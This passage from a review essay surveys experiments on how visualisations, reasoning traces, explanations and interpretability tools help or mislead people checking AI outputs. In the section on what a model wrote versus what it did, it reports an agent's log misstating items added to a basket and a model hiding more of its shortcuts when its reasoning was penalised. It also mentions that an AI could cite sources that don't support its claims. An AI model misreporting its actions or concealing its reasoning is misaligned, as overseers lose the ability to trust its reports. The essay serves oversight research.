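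4. A language model translates each conclusion and its premises into logical formulas, and then into code for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together.
5. ReasonDiag draws the sentences as circles, with lines from premises to conclusions. It marks errors in red and puts a red outline around any sentence that depends on one.

For the Hubble trace, the result should look roughly like this:

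```
"launched in 1992" ───→ "2025 − 1992" ───→ "33 years"
 false: red              follows:           follows:
                         red outline        red outline
```

The separate checks are useful because the subtraction is correct and only its premise is false. A reader who sees a wrong answer can follow the red lines back to the launch year.

The logic check depends on the translation as well as the solver. Z3 checks the translated formulas, so if the language model mistranslates a sentence, that sentence may pass or fail for the wrong reason. It is also unclear which test ReasonDiag runs. As described, Z3 checks whether the premises and the conclusion can all be true together, which would detect a contradiction but not a leap in reasoning. "The invoice is for 7,200 euros" and "the manager approved it" can both be true, although the second does not follow from the first. To find that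 gap, a solver has to look for a case in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues say that even a small leap makes a sentence fail, which fits this second test better.

The error checker was tested on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences, which human annotators had labelled. Recall is the share of faulty sentences that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right.

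| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.801 | 0.306 |
| GPT-5 answering "error or not" for each sentence | 0.658 | 0.432 |

On an average trace, ReasonDiag found four-fifths of the errors, but about seven in ten of its red marks were wrong. The simpler method missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. ReasonDiag found more errors than the simpler method on seven of the 13 traces, the same number on three and fewer on three, so this sample is too small to be sure which method finds more errors in general.

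Nearly half of the false marks (44%) came from the links between sentences. In one trace, the fact-checker rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive whole numbers because its search had found a similar but different claim. ReasonDiag then marked a run of 18 sentences as wrong. Drawing the links helps here, because someone who reads the first sentence in the run can dismiss all 18 marks at once. But the reader has to know that the statement about sums is true.

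Chen, Sritharan and colleagues chose high recall, reasoning that people can check a false alarm but will probably not find an error that the software has missed. This makes sense as long as people keep checking, but an overseer who finds that most red marks are mistaken may start to ignore them. Errors that ReasonDiag misses also look the same as correct sentences in the display, so an overseer may assume they have been verified because the check looks formal.

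The test with people did not measure error detection, so it is unknown whether overseers would react in these ways. Sixteen participants used ReasonDiag on two traces, then rated it on a scale of 1 to 7. It averaged 6.25 for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. The test had no control group with plain text, and the results do not include how many judgements were right. The claim that ReasonDiag works better than reading the text is therefore based on users' opinions.

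In two of the sessions, the links did help users find errors. A mathematics student started from the final answer, followed the red lines back, and found a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing it. A machine learning student traced an answer about a baseball player to a sentence in which the model had said it was unsure of a claim. Later sentences repeated the claim as fact, with no new evidence. A reader could easily miss either error in a long text. Other users complained about tangled lines, and one found it "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

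*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) presents software that draws reasoning as trees and sequences. Its abstract makes a similar claim, that the software improves error detection, but with even less evidence. The evaluation summarised in the abstract covers how reliably the software reads a model's output, how fast it runs and how usable it is.

### Timelines and blocks

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared two displays of long AI reasoning traces with the raw text. Both displays grouped the trace into phases, such as defining the problem and checking the answer, with a short summary of each. One showed the phases as expandable blocks, and the other showed them along a timeline. Each of the 18 participants used all three formats on different problems.

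| Outcome | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (median, 0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (median) | 14.6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

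The displays helped people describe the reasoning but not judge the answer. The second row barely tests understanding, because the displays themselves show the share of the trace spent on checking. The last row is also weak evidence, because the questions were so easy that 17 people judged the answer correctly with the raw text, which left room for only one more correct judgement. Participants still strongly preferred the displays, and only one chose the raw text as the best format.

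Felder and colleagues also designed a node-link diagram but dropped it after a trial with four experts. One liked its arrows, but the others preferred the blocks and the timeline. In dense traces, the lines crossed and readers had to search the page, so the diagram had no advantage over reading from top to bottom or left to right. The trial measured only preferences in a very small group, but the reason makes sense for a trace that mostly runs in a single sequence, because an arrow from each sentence to the next only repeats the order of the text. ReasonDiag's lines carry more information because they connect conclusions to premises that may be many sentences earlier.

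### Longer tasks by AI agents

An agent that browses the web or changes software produces a record of actions as well as text. Three small studies tested new displays of such records. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) showed the work of coding agents as a series of linked steps that users could open. *AgentGUI* (2026) compared a new interface for long agent runs with an existing dashboard. In *HANSEL* (2026), the same people checked web agents' answers with interactive evidence and with an ordinary interface that showed the answer and links to its sources. They could see the agent's actions step by step with both.

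| Study | People | What they had to do | Correct with new display | Correct with old display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer questions about what happened, where errors occurred and why | 95% | 76% |
| *AgentGUI* | 8 | Find key information in a run | 93% | 80% |
| *HANSEL* | 14 | Decide whether the agent's answer was right | 82.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement was smallest in the HANSEL study, the only one of the three in which people had to accept or reject an answer. They made two more correct decisions in every 28, a difference that was not significant. The studies are too small and too different to prove that displays help more with understanding than with judgement, but ReTrace's results also suggest that they do.

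Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a flowchart in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, on Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system in which an agent uses a web browser while a person supervises. In the first study, participants used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Some tasks went badly even with a person watching. For example, 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result.

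The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's process, a display that used citations, and one organised around a specification. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the most errors with the specification display, which they also liked most, and the fewest with the flowchart, which they liked least.

This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, in which the graph group did best, but the two diagrams contained different things. Zhou's graph included every number and operation, so a reader who looked at each part would come across the error. The flowchart summarised the agent's process, and an agent can follow a sensible process and still misread a price. For the aquarium, a summary might look like this:

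```
find day price ──→ find pass price ──→ multiply by visits ──→ subtract
```

Nothing in this chart would look wrong if the agent had charged the family for a two-year-old who gets in free. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process was reasonable. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse, but participants felt lost when a display left the process out.

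For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that stated what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had only 12 participants, so all three figures are rough, but they fit what sceptics of such displays would predict, which is that readers spend less time and feel surer but catch few if any more errors.

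### What the model wrote and what it did

A display of a trace or log can show only what the model wrote. In Grunde-McLaughlin's first study, one participant ordered garlic puffs and fries along with a pizza. The agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A graph of the log would also have shown three items.

Reasoning traces are harder to check than a shopping basket because no browser window shows what the model computed. Felder and colleagues take no position in ReTrace on whether a trace matches the process behind the answer. Training can also widen the gap between the two. In a small run described in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the share of shortcuts that a model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% when its written reasoning was penalised. A graph of a trace that omits a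 shortcut would omit it too.

ReasonDiag's fact-checker uses evidence from outside the trace, which helps catch false claims but not omitted ones. ReasonDiag also works on summaries of traces, but then it checks only the summary.

Records that software makes independently of the agent are more reliable for questions about actions. Before designing their tool, Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, who doubted agents' own summaries and wanted displays based on actions they could verify. The tool therefore records events such as commands and file changes. For the invoice agent, an equivalent diagram would be drawn from the bank's payment records and the order database. It would show a payment without an order even if the agent claimed to have found a matching order, but it could not show why the agent paid.

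## Experiments on explanations and trust in AI answers

Many AI systems give overseers no diagram or log of the work, only an explanation with each answer, such as a paragraph of argument, the model's reasoning trace, or an image with the important areas highlighted. Few experiments on such explanations have used formal notation. But unlike most studies of diagrams, several recorded how often people accepted correct answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

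### Five versions of a hard science problem

People who can solve a problem themselves may ignore the explanation, so Palod and colleagues chose problems that most of their participants could not solve. The problems came from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, and the participants were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and lost 25 cents of a possible bonus for each mistake.

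Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, in which a different model argued that the answer was correct. A third saw a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer. The fourth saw R1's full reasoning trace, and the fifth saw a short summary of it.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
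|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

The last two columns give sensitivity (d′) and reluctance to object (c), calculated from the published acceptance rates.

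Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they lead people to accept more answers, right or wrong. This describes the one-sided explanations fairly well, since they raised acceptance of both, though much more for correct answers. It doesn't fit the traces, because people who saw one accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers and no more of the wrong ones. If the traces had only persuaded people, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too.

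In signal detection terms, the trace group was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a higher d′) but also more inclined to accept answers in general. For wrong answers, these two changes cancelled out. The group with two-sided explanations had almost the same gain in d′ with no change in bias, so it caught more of the errors, but it still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

The paper's measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, also fits poorly with its conclusion. False trust was highest with no explanation (47.3%), lower with traces (41.9%) and lowest with two-sided explanations (40.9%). Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for answers without explanations to the participants' limited knowledge, but random assignment should have made that knowledge similar in every group.

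The statistical tests compare each group only with the two-sided one, so they don't show whether traces were better or worse than no explanation. Two comparisons were significant. People with two-sided explanations made more correct judgements than people with bare answers (p = 0.032) and accepted fewer wrong answers than people with one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for the twelve comparisons of this kind. Traces did not differ significantly from two-sided explanations in accuracy or in either acceptance rate. A rough calculation that treats all the judgements as independent puts the gain in d′ from traces at 0.42, give or take 0.5. The experiment is therefore too small to show that traces help people, and it gives no good evidence that traces mislead them.

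### Helpful explanations and muddled ones

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found 83% of the one-sided explanations helpful but only 56.5% of the traces. A different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards to justify an answer it had been given, so participants' sense of understanding the AI was a poor guide to whether an explanation described what the AI did.

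Whether people found a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The published figures imply that they accepted about 84% of the wrong answers when they found the trace helpful, and about 22% when they did not. They rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted the answer. But about 56% of answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, against 45% of the others, so a muddled trace may be a warning sign.

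If so, software that turns a muddled trace into a tidy summary or graph could remove a useful clue. The summary group's lower d′ fits this idea, but the difference between summaries and traces could easily be due to chance.

The two-sided explanations were less specific than they sound. In the example that Palod and colleagues print, R1 had calculated an integral correctly, and the arguments against its answer list possible mistakes that it had not made, such as forgetting to halve the result. An overseer could write similar doubts about almost any calculation. The explanations may still have been useful as a checklist. People who saw them also accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw no explanation, so they did not simply become more suspicious.

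### Sources and contradictions

An explanation can also give people a way to check the answer elsewhere. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 US adults factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from an invented AI called Theta, sometimes with an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

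| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves.

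Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. Most of this increase was a change in bias (c rose from 0.61 to 0.86). Sources raised d′ by about half a point and hardly affected bias, much like the two-sided explanations. But when people saw an explanation along with the sources, their acceptance of wrong answers went back up by almost nine points.

Explanations also made people less curious. Among people who saw a wrong answer, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question when it came without an explanation, compared with 28% when it came with one. Overseers who don't ask follow-up questions are less likely to find the error.

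Participants opened links in only about a quarter of the tasks that included them. Some used the sources as intended, writing that they had changed their answer because a source contradicted Theta. Others said that the presence of links made an answer more credible, which an AI could exploit by citing sources that don't support its claims. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, so the results probably represent a best case for providing sources.

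Some of the explanations contained their own evidence of error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people were less likely to accept a wrong answer with one of these than with a consistent explanation or none at all. With only three such explanations, something else about those questions could have caused the difference. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as 213 million and 430 million. A more formal layout would make this contradiction hard to miss:

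```
claim:  Brazil ÷ South America  >  0.67
data:   213 ÷ 430               =  0.50
```

This worked because the explanation contained the true figures. If the AI had made up a population of 300 million for Brazil, the second line would have come to 0.70, and the layout would have made a false claim look well supported.

### Explanations of chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialists. An AI suggested one finding for each image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four formats: the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map, or with both. A heat map colours the areas of the image that most influenced the model. It is closer to a formal notation than a sentence is, because each colour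 stands for a number.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. But when the AI was wrong, participants did 6.2 points worse with text alone than with the heat map, and 7.3 points worse than with both. They still liked the text best, and they believed the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the same model made every suggestion.

Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can be mostly correct even when the suggestion is wrong, for example if it accurately describes a shadow on the lung but the shadow has another cause. This gives four combinations:

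| | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | Supports a correct suggestion | Casts doubt on a correct suggestion |
| AI wrong | Makes the error convincing | Helps expose the error |

When the AI was wrong but the text explanation was one of the more correct ones, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation. Accurate details made the false conclusion more believable. The combined format worked best when a correct suggestion had a good explanation or a wrong suggestion had a bad one, raising accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. When the quality of the explanation and the suggestion did not match, people tended to do worse than with no explanation, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

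So these explanations helped doctors catch errors mainly when the AI explained its errors badly. A model that learns to write better explanations without becoming more accurate could be harder to oversee. A diagram in which every box is true but the conclusion is false could also make errors harder to catch.

### Laypeople and family doctors

The largest of these medical studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared people with and without medical training. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. The study asked 623 members of the public to decide whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each participant judged each of 12 photographs both with and without the AI, which was right about 10 of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when participants had the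 AI's prediction.

| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People did best overall with text explanations, but text also hurt them most when the AI was wrong, because it led them to follow the AI more often. This helped overall because the AI was right five times out of six. If the changes in the table held at other levels of AI accuracy, people would do better with the bare prediction than with text whenever the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A company that tested only a reliable model would conclude that written explanations help its overseers.

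The language model rarely invented features of the skin. It more often applied vague criteria to features that were hard to see, and in one case it supported a false diagnosis of melanoma by writing that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A notation with exact definitions would leave less room for this, but people without medical training still might not know how much asymmetry is normal.

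Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on the harder task of naming the skin disease themselves. Without AI, the doctors were right about only 11.5% of cases. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with text, but the difference between the two was not significant. Text did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

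The researchers found that wrong advice with text did not mislead the doctors the way it misled the public. This is encouraging, but the doctors got about one case in nine right, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The two groups also had different tasks, as Xu and colleagues point out, so the comparison can't show how much medical training protects against wrong advice.

When the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision. Asking overseers to write down a verdict first would be an easy precaution wherever they can reach one without the AI.

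Other studies of specialists are more favourable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added (p = 0.013). Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. These averages can't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors or followed more of its correct advice. The difference matters because explanations raised dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their own diagnoses in a related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*.

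The format of the text may matter as well. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in which radiologists made 2,020 assessments with different kinds of language model output. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning and were also better at judging when to rely on it. A differential diagnosis, which lists the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Doctors use such lists routinely, so familiarity evidently doesn't always make a format safe.

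### Making a wrong path easy to see

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations help when they make answers easier to check, which could account for these mixed results. They add that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right.

They tested this account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes because it is easy to vary how hard a maze is. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the one it thought was connected to the start. It was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall. In a short stretch of maze, where S is the start and the vertical bar is a wall, the different explanations of a wrong answer would look like this:

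```
Highlighted path        S • • • ┃ • • • → exit C
Path stops at the wall  S • • • ┃         exit C
Colour changes          S • • • ┃ ○ ○ ○ → exit C
Written directions      right, right, right, right, right, right, right
```

The first study compared the highlighted path with the AI's answer alone. In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighting made no difference to overreliance, presumably because people could solve the maze about as quickly as they could check the path. It made no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes either. In 50 by 50 mazes, people with the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

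The second study replaced the highlighted path with written directions. The two formats were informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's terms, because anyone with the maze could draw the path from the directions. But to find the error in the directions, readers had to trace each step on the maze and notice when the path crossed a wall. Overreliance was higher with the directions than with the highlighting, and about the same as with no explanation.

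This is some of the best evidence that changing the notation can help people catch errors, because the path was the same, the directions were exact, and only the effort of checking differed. It also shows that an exact notation can be useless to an overseer if it takes too long to follow.

In the third study, the researchers made the errors more obvious, and when the path changed colour at the wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong answers, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent. A company could rarely copy the design, because the software would have to detect where the AI went wrong to change the colour. If it could do that, it could simply reject the answer.

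In the fourth study, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. If one AI answer in five is wrong and a careful check always finds the right exit, checking adds an average of 0.2 cents per maze to their earnings at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. With a more reliable AI that gets only one answer in fifty wrong, checking adds 90% less, so overseers have less reason to make the effort unless checking also becomes easier.

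The last study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer credits. They gave up about 19 credits more for highlighting than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighting in a medium maze than in an easy one. Their preferences therefore matched what helped them, unlike those of the doctors who liked written explanations best. Perhaps people find it easier to tell which explanation saves them work than which one is misleading them.

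Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unrealistically good, because every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules. An AI system could instead give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks sound. The maze task was also a game with little at stake. The results support the general idea that people check more when checking is easy and worthwhile, but they don't show how often a real explanation makes checking easy.

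### Explanations that allow verification

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2024). It is not enough for the explanation to be easy to understand or to describe the AI's reasoning. They also argue that for most tasks, no kind of explanation makes the answer easy to verify, which would account for the many experiments that found no benefit from explanations.

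A maze is an exception because the explanation can prove the answer. If the highlighted path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct, however the AI found it. Most medical explanations don't allow this kind of check. For example, a doctor may confirm that there is a shadow where the heat map is red and still not know whether it is pneumonia.

The small mazes show that being able to check an explanation is not enough to make it useful. People could check the highlighted path there too, but it did not help because they could easily manage without it. Together, the two accounts imply that an explanation should be most useful when the task is hard to do, easy to check with the explanation, and hard to check without it.

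If the invoice agent says "this payment looks normal for this supplier," the accountant has nothing to check. "The invoice matches order 318" is better, especially with a link to the order, because the accountant can open it and compare the amounts. A formula or diagram would add little to that link. But if the order has 300 lines, a table that puts each line next to the matching invoice line could cut the work from an hour to a few minutes.

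Much of the other evidence fits this view. Sources and contradictions both gave Kim's participants something to check, and participants were less likely to accept wrong answers when either was present. The STL experiments also fit, since an exact specification did not give readers an easy way to find a plan that satisfied it but still lost.

Palod's results are harder to fit to the theory, because the traces and two-sided explanations seemed to help a little even though participants mostly could not verify the answers. When people said they could not solve the problem at all, 58.9% of their judgements were right with a trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. If that difference is real, people may have checked a few steps without being able to check the whole solution, which would make verification a matter of degree. But this makes the theory difficult to refute, because anyone can say afterwards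 that an explanation that helped must have allowed some verification. Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how easy each explanation is to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did.

### Whether a formal look persuades by itself

The experiments so far varied both the content and the appearance of explanations. Testing whether formality alone persuades people requires adding something that looks formal but gives the reader no information.

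In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research described in two abstracts, one of which had an extra sentence containing an equation. The equation came from an unrelated paper and made no sense in the abstract. On average, people rated an abstract higher when it included the equation, though those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology did not. Sceptics of formal notation would expect this pattern, in which the people least able to judge the symbols give them the most credit. However, the participants were rating the quality of research in general. They had no error to find, and rating too generously had no consequences for them.

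Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported a larger effect for charts in *Blinded with Science* (2016). People read a short text about a drug, and some also saw a simple chart that repeated a number from the text. Of those who saw the chart, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of the others. Tal and Wansink also reported that seeing a drug's chemical formula made people think the drug worked better.

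Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen repeated the chart experiment four times but could not reproduce the effect, and they published the results in 2018. People who saw the chart were no more convinced than people who saw only the text, and in some of the experiments they were less convinced. The chart may have slightly helped people understand the figure. Another reason not to rely on the original result is that Cornell University concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting research data.

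Brain scans have a similar history. A 2008 paper reported that readers found arguments about the mind more convincing when a picture of a brain came with them. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to replicate this in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found the picture had little or no effect. Other researchers' tests with pictures have given little support to the idea that people trust anything that looks scientific, though it is plausible and may be true of some readers and some symbols.

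The AI experiments also give little support to the idea. In both the X-ray and the melanoma studies, ordinary prose misled people more easily than heat maps did. In the mazes, where the written directions were exact but tedious to follow, people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did without any explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that an explanation people can't easily follow does not automatically increase trust. Fluent prose may persuade more because readers can follow it easily and feel that they have understood.

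None of these studies compared the same false argument in prose and in formal notation, so they can't rule out that formulas or proofs have a persuasive effect of their own. An experiment on the invoice agent could test this directly. Some overseers would see its reasons for each payment in plain English, and others would see the same reasons followed by a line such as this:

```
risk = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ = 0.03  <  0.05
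```

If nothing on the page defines the symbols, and the same kind of line appears with every payment, right or wrong, the line gives the overseer no evidence. Any rise in the acceptance of wrong payments would then come from the line's appearance. The experiment would need to include both accountants and people with mathematical training, because Eriksson's results suggest the two groups might react differently.

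## Tests of whether seeing inside a model helps people find its faults

An explanation of one answer leaves most of the model hidden. Researchers can also show people how the model works, or give them tools for examining it, in the hope that they notice faults before the faults cause harm. Some of the clearest experiments used models small enough to print on a page.

### A pricing model with its weights on show

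*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear regression model. The model multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants saw the predicted price and the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predicted price without the weights.

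The model did not account for the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added $700,000 for the two surplus bathrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who saw the model's weights could have worked this out, but in the first experiment they corrected the price less than people who did not see them (p = 0.003).

| Experiment | People | What was new | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting the error |
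|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, near the US median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people read a warning about the odd mix of rooms | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. The last two experiments fit this explanation, since the harm disappeared when people had already thought about the apartment or when a message pointed out what was odd about it.

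Seeing the weights helped people predict the model's output, but only when the model used just two features. On ordinary apartments, people who saw this simple model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than others followed those of a hidden model with eight features. The weights therefore seem to have made people less sensitive to this particular error rather than more trusting in general.

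The evidence has limits. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it had no true price, and each participant saw only one or two such cases. The participants were also members of the public with no special knowledge of property or statistics.

The researchers themselves used the weights to find the fault. They noticed how much the model added to the price for each bathroom, designed the unusual apartments around that, and say this would have been harder if the weights had been hidden. They were auditing the model and had time to consider where it would go wrong, while the participants had to judge one price after another. Showing the weights can evidently help auditors and still make it harder to judge individual prices.

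### Data scientists and their charts

Professionals might do better, since they know what the numbers mean. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues tested data scientists with two existing tools. One fits a model with a separate curve for each feature, showing how that feature changes the prediction. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

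The researchers watched 11 data scientists use the tools on data with planted problems, and also surveyed 197 data scientists. For one problem, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which caused a sudden spike at that age in the curve for age. A careful reader should suspect the data, because nothing special happens to people's incomes at exactly 38. The study found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and few could describe the charts accurately.

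*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared how practitioners performed with and without interpretability tools in a controlled experiment with 119 participants. Those with the tools spent about a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model than those without them.

Kaur and colleagues attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. If so, the charts may have given people a reason to stop looking, even if nothing in them was misleading. An employer could test whether the charts misled people or led them to stop early by requiring both groups to spend the same time on the task.

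### Planted defects in image classifiers

*Interpreting Interpretability* planted problems in the data. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) instead planted defects in the models and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

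| Model | Median ratings with the three kinds of heat map |
|---|---|
| No planted defect | 4, 4, 3 |
| Learned to rely on the background | 2, 2, 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1, 2, 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because its predictions were visibly wrong. They were less sure about rejecting the model that relied on the background, although the heat maps clearly highlighted the background. Most testers said the highlighting was not where they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

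No group saw the predictions without heat maps, so the experiment can't show how much the heat maps added. A second experiment, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), did include such a group. In it, 200 people judged models that identified dog breeds, and about half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned some participants, but not others, about the kind of false clue a model might have learned.

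Besides heat maps, the researchers tested concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes. They also tested lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Shown with the prediction | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
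|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no tool led people to reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only the concept scores did so with a warning. But even without a warning, people with heat maps or concept scores gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions gave both the same median rating. These tools may therefore have raised some doubt, though not enough for people to reject the model. People who saw the training images rated both models lower, which looks more like general suspicion than better detection.

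The success of the concept scores depends on the warning. Somebody has to name a concept before the tool can test for it, so the tool suits an auditor who already suspects a particular flaw. For example, an auditor of the invoice agent would have to think that the agent might rely on the supplier's name before testing for it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested heat maps without human participants, using models that estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. They added a hospital tag to the images of the youngest children, so that a model learned to use the tag. The heat maps highlighted the tag in that model, but also in a model that did not use it. The heat maps did not reliably reveal when a model depended on a blurred background, which has no sharp shape to highlight. An auditor who trusted them could therefore object to a sound model or miss a faulty one.

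### A robot that displayed its own state

A study of a robot gives more encouraging evidence. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, showed 122 people videos of someone trying to teach a robot the name of an object. Each of three videos contained a different mistake by the teacher:

- The teacher turned the object so that the robot could not see its printed marker, which is all that the robot can recognise.
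- The teacher said "It is a cup" when the robot could process only "This is a cup".
- The teacher named the object before showing it, when the robot needed the opposite order.

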